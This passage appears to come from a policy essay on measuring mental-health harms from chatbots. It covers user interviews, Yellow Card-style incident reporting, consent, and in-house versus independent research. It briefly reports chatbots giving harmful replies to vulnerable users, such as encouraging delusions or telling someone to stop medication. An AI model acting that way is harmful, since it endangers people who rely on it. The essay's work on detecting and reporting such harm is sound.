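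This review is meant to prevent violence, not to find out what happened to people. For users who may harm themselves, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes ChatGPT responding mainly within the chat, by showing local crisis services and encouraging the person to contact someone they trust. The chat may not show whether they did. Follow-up interviews with consenting users would help OpenAI learn which suggestions people act on.

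OpenAI also uses language models to look for problems across millions of conversations, describe what went wrong and estimate the effect on the user. OpenAI says some of the problems found this way appeared to be imperceptible to people. This is a useful way to find faults in a chatbot, but the effect on the user is still inferred from text. The company could check these estimates by asking a sample of those users.

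Clinicians can also help by recognising dangerous replies that users found comforting. OpenAI says that it works with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries and that it was setting up an advisory group on mental health, youth development and how people use computers. But when licensed professionals in the advice trial rated how harmful a chatbot's replies were, they agreed little (kappa 0.11 to 0.35). An adviser who reads a chat also has no more information than the classifier about what the user did next.

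OpenAI's tests mostly judge replies. It reports that GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses in cases of suicide and self-harm improved by 39 per cent after it gave the model short summaries of relevant earlier conversations. It also says graders rated the summaries 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Better replies probably help users, but the company would need to follow them over time to find out how much.

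### Reports from users, families and clinicians

Interviews with a sample of users will miss very rare harms, and so will a trial. Similarly, a drug side effect that occurs in one patient in 50,000 seldom appears before the drug goes on sale, so regulators collect reports of suspected side effects afterwards. In the UK, patients and doctors can report them through the medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme.

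*Technological folie à deux* (2025) proposes a similar platform for chatbots, open to users and to professionals such as teachers and therapists. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting the Yellow Card scheme itself, and recommends that developers also give families a way to report harmful behaviour. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues more generally for government-run reporting of AI incidents.

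Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) offer the most detailed design in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. After studying reporting systems for medicines, transport and computer security, they recommend two tiers. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, while users and other businesses could report anything else voluntarily. They favour a narrow list at first, because vague rules flood an agency with trivial reports, and regular reviews so that the list can grow.

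Whether a reporting duty would have covered Allan Brooks, who complained to OpenAI three times, depends on how it is worded. He would have been left out if it applied only to deaths and hospital admissions. A duty to report any user who describes serious psychological harm and supplies evidence would have covered him, but it would also bring in many cases that nobody could verify.

A chatbot report would need details that a drug report doesn't. A company can change a chatbot overnight, while a drug stays the same from month to month, so the report should include dates and, if possible, the model. It should also cover the person's sleep, medication, earlier illness and use of other chatbots.

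Like the Human Line's forms, such reports can't show how common a harm is. Gailmard and colleagues note that harms are under-reported in voluntary systems even when the law protects those who report. Companies can mainly use the reports as leads. If five families describe a chatbot that told someone to stop taking medication, researchers can add this to the codebook, search for similar chats and interview users to find out how common it is. People who monitor AI incidents often have to rely on news stories and company statements. For example, the case study of chatbots and self-harm in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) draws on a warning from a psychological association and figures from OpenAI.

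### Consent, distress and delay

To interview flagged users, the company must connect a sensitive label to a named person, which tools such as Clio usually prevent. People may be horrified to learn that a program marked them as isolated. They also have reason to worry about who reads their chats. Citing leaked documents, Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people were reading ChatGPT prompts, some with sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. But researchers can ask permission before reading chats, and participants should be able to agree to an interview while refusing that access.

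An invitation to an interview could reveal that the company had flagged a user's chats. Flagged and unflagged users should therefore get the same letter, which should say that the company chose some recipients through automated analysis of their chats. Interviewers shouldn't know who was flagged, because they might look harder for harm in that group, but a clinician who does know can be on call. A user's consent doesn't cover other people mentioned in the chats, so researchers should remove details about relatives, partners and colleagues before sharing anything.

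Questions about a lost relationship or a delusion can be upsetting. In the advice trial, participants knew that the advice came from a language model, and after each session the researchers told them how to get mental health support. A second model checked every reply before participants saw it, and the chatbot rewrote any it flagged. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Those participants were members of the general public, but a study that seeks out people in delusional spirals needs clinicians from the start, and some people will be too ill to give meaningful consent.

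A company could interview users all year round and add each new kind of case to a set of tests to run on new models before release. If it started a new interview study for every model, it would never catch up. Luettgau and colleagues, for example, collected their data in July 2025 and published in November, and the version of GPT-4o they tested was already more than a year old when they began. The codebook would also remain useful when models change, because people tell a chatbot that they are cancelling dinner in much the same words whichever one they use.

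A company can delay a safety change even after the research is finished. According to the Times investigation, OpenAI did not act on the suggested break reminders for months, even though the study was finished. Some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. They may have been right about the evidence, but a break reminder is easy to add and withdraw, so the company could have tried it on some users while it gathered more evidence.

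### Who should do the research?

A company that avoids interviews would still hold chats and complaints that could be used as evidence against it, and it would be less able to fix the problem. Lawyers may still advise it not to look for harm, because its findings could also become evidence. The risk is real. In June 2026, several US states subpoenaed OpenAI about user safety while it was preparing to go public, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*.

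The law could make it less risky for companies to report harms honestly. Gailmard and colleagues point to the American system for reporting near misses in aviation, under which people who file a report are protected from some penalties, including the suspension of a pilot's licence. A similar rule for AI might stop a voluntary report from counting as an admission of fault. The rule should still let injured users sue, because otherwise the company would have less reason to prevent injuries.

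A company that studies its own product also has a stake in the results. It chooses the definition of harm, the wording of the classifier and whether to publish. Outside researchers avoid some of these pressures but lack access to most of the data.

| Arrangement | What it makes possible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | Researchers can sample any user, read linked chats with consent and change the product | The company can shelve the results, and users may not want to criticise it to its face |
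| Independent | Researchers can publish freely and reach relatives and former users | They can't draw a random sample of users, so they can't repeat the calculation with flagged and unflagged groups |
| Shared data | The company draws the sample, and an outside team conducts the interviews and holds the answers | The company can withdraw its cooperation |

Sharing the work between the company and an outside team suits the calculation best. The company would send the invitations, and the outside team would judge every interview before learning who had been flagged. The company would get the totals and anonymous descriptions, but not the names of people who said its product had harmed them. Before the work starts, both sides should sign an agreement that fixes the definition of harm and lets the outside team publish whatever it finds.

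Company funding also complicates researchers' independence. OpenAI and Google helped fund *DelusionEval*, which nevertheless reported harmful behaviour in every model it tested, including theirs. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* suggests that companies pay into an independent fund for research on widely used chatbots. Researchers would then depend less on the goodwill of any one company, though they would still need its data.

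The chats of users who have died are some of the most important data, because they could show what a chatbot said to people whom no interviewer can now reach. *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* (Giacomazzo, October 2026) reported that Laura Reiley urged OpenAI to give researchers access to these chats after the death of her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg. But Rottenberg had not told her family how serious her condition was, and other users may have had secrets they never wanted anyone to read. A company could ask users in advance whether researchers, relatives or nobody may read their chats after they die, much as some countries ask people about organ donation.
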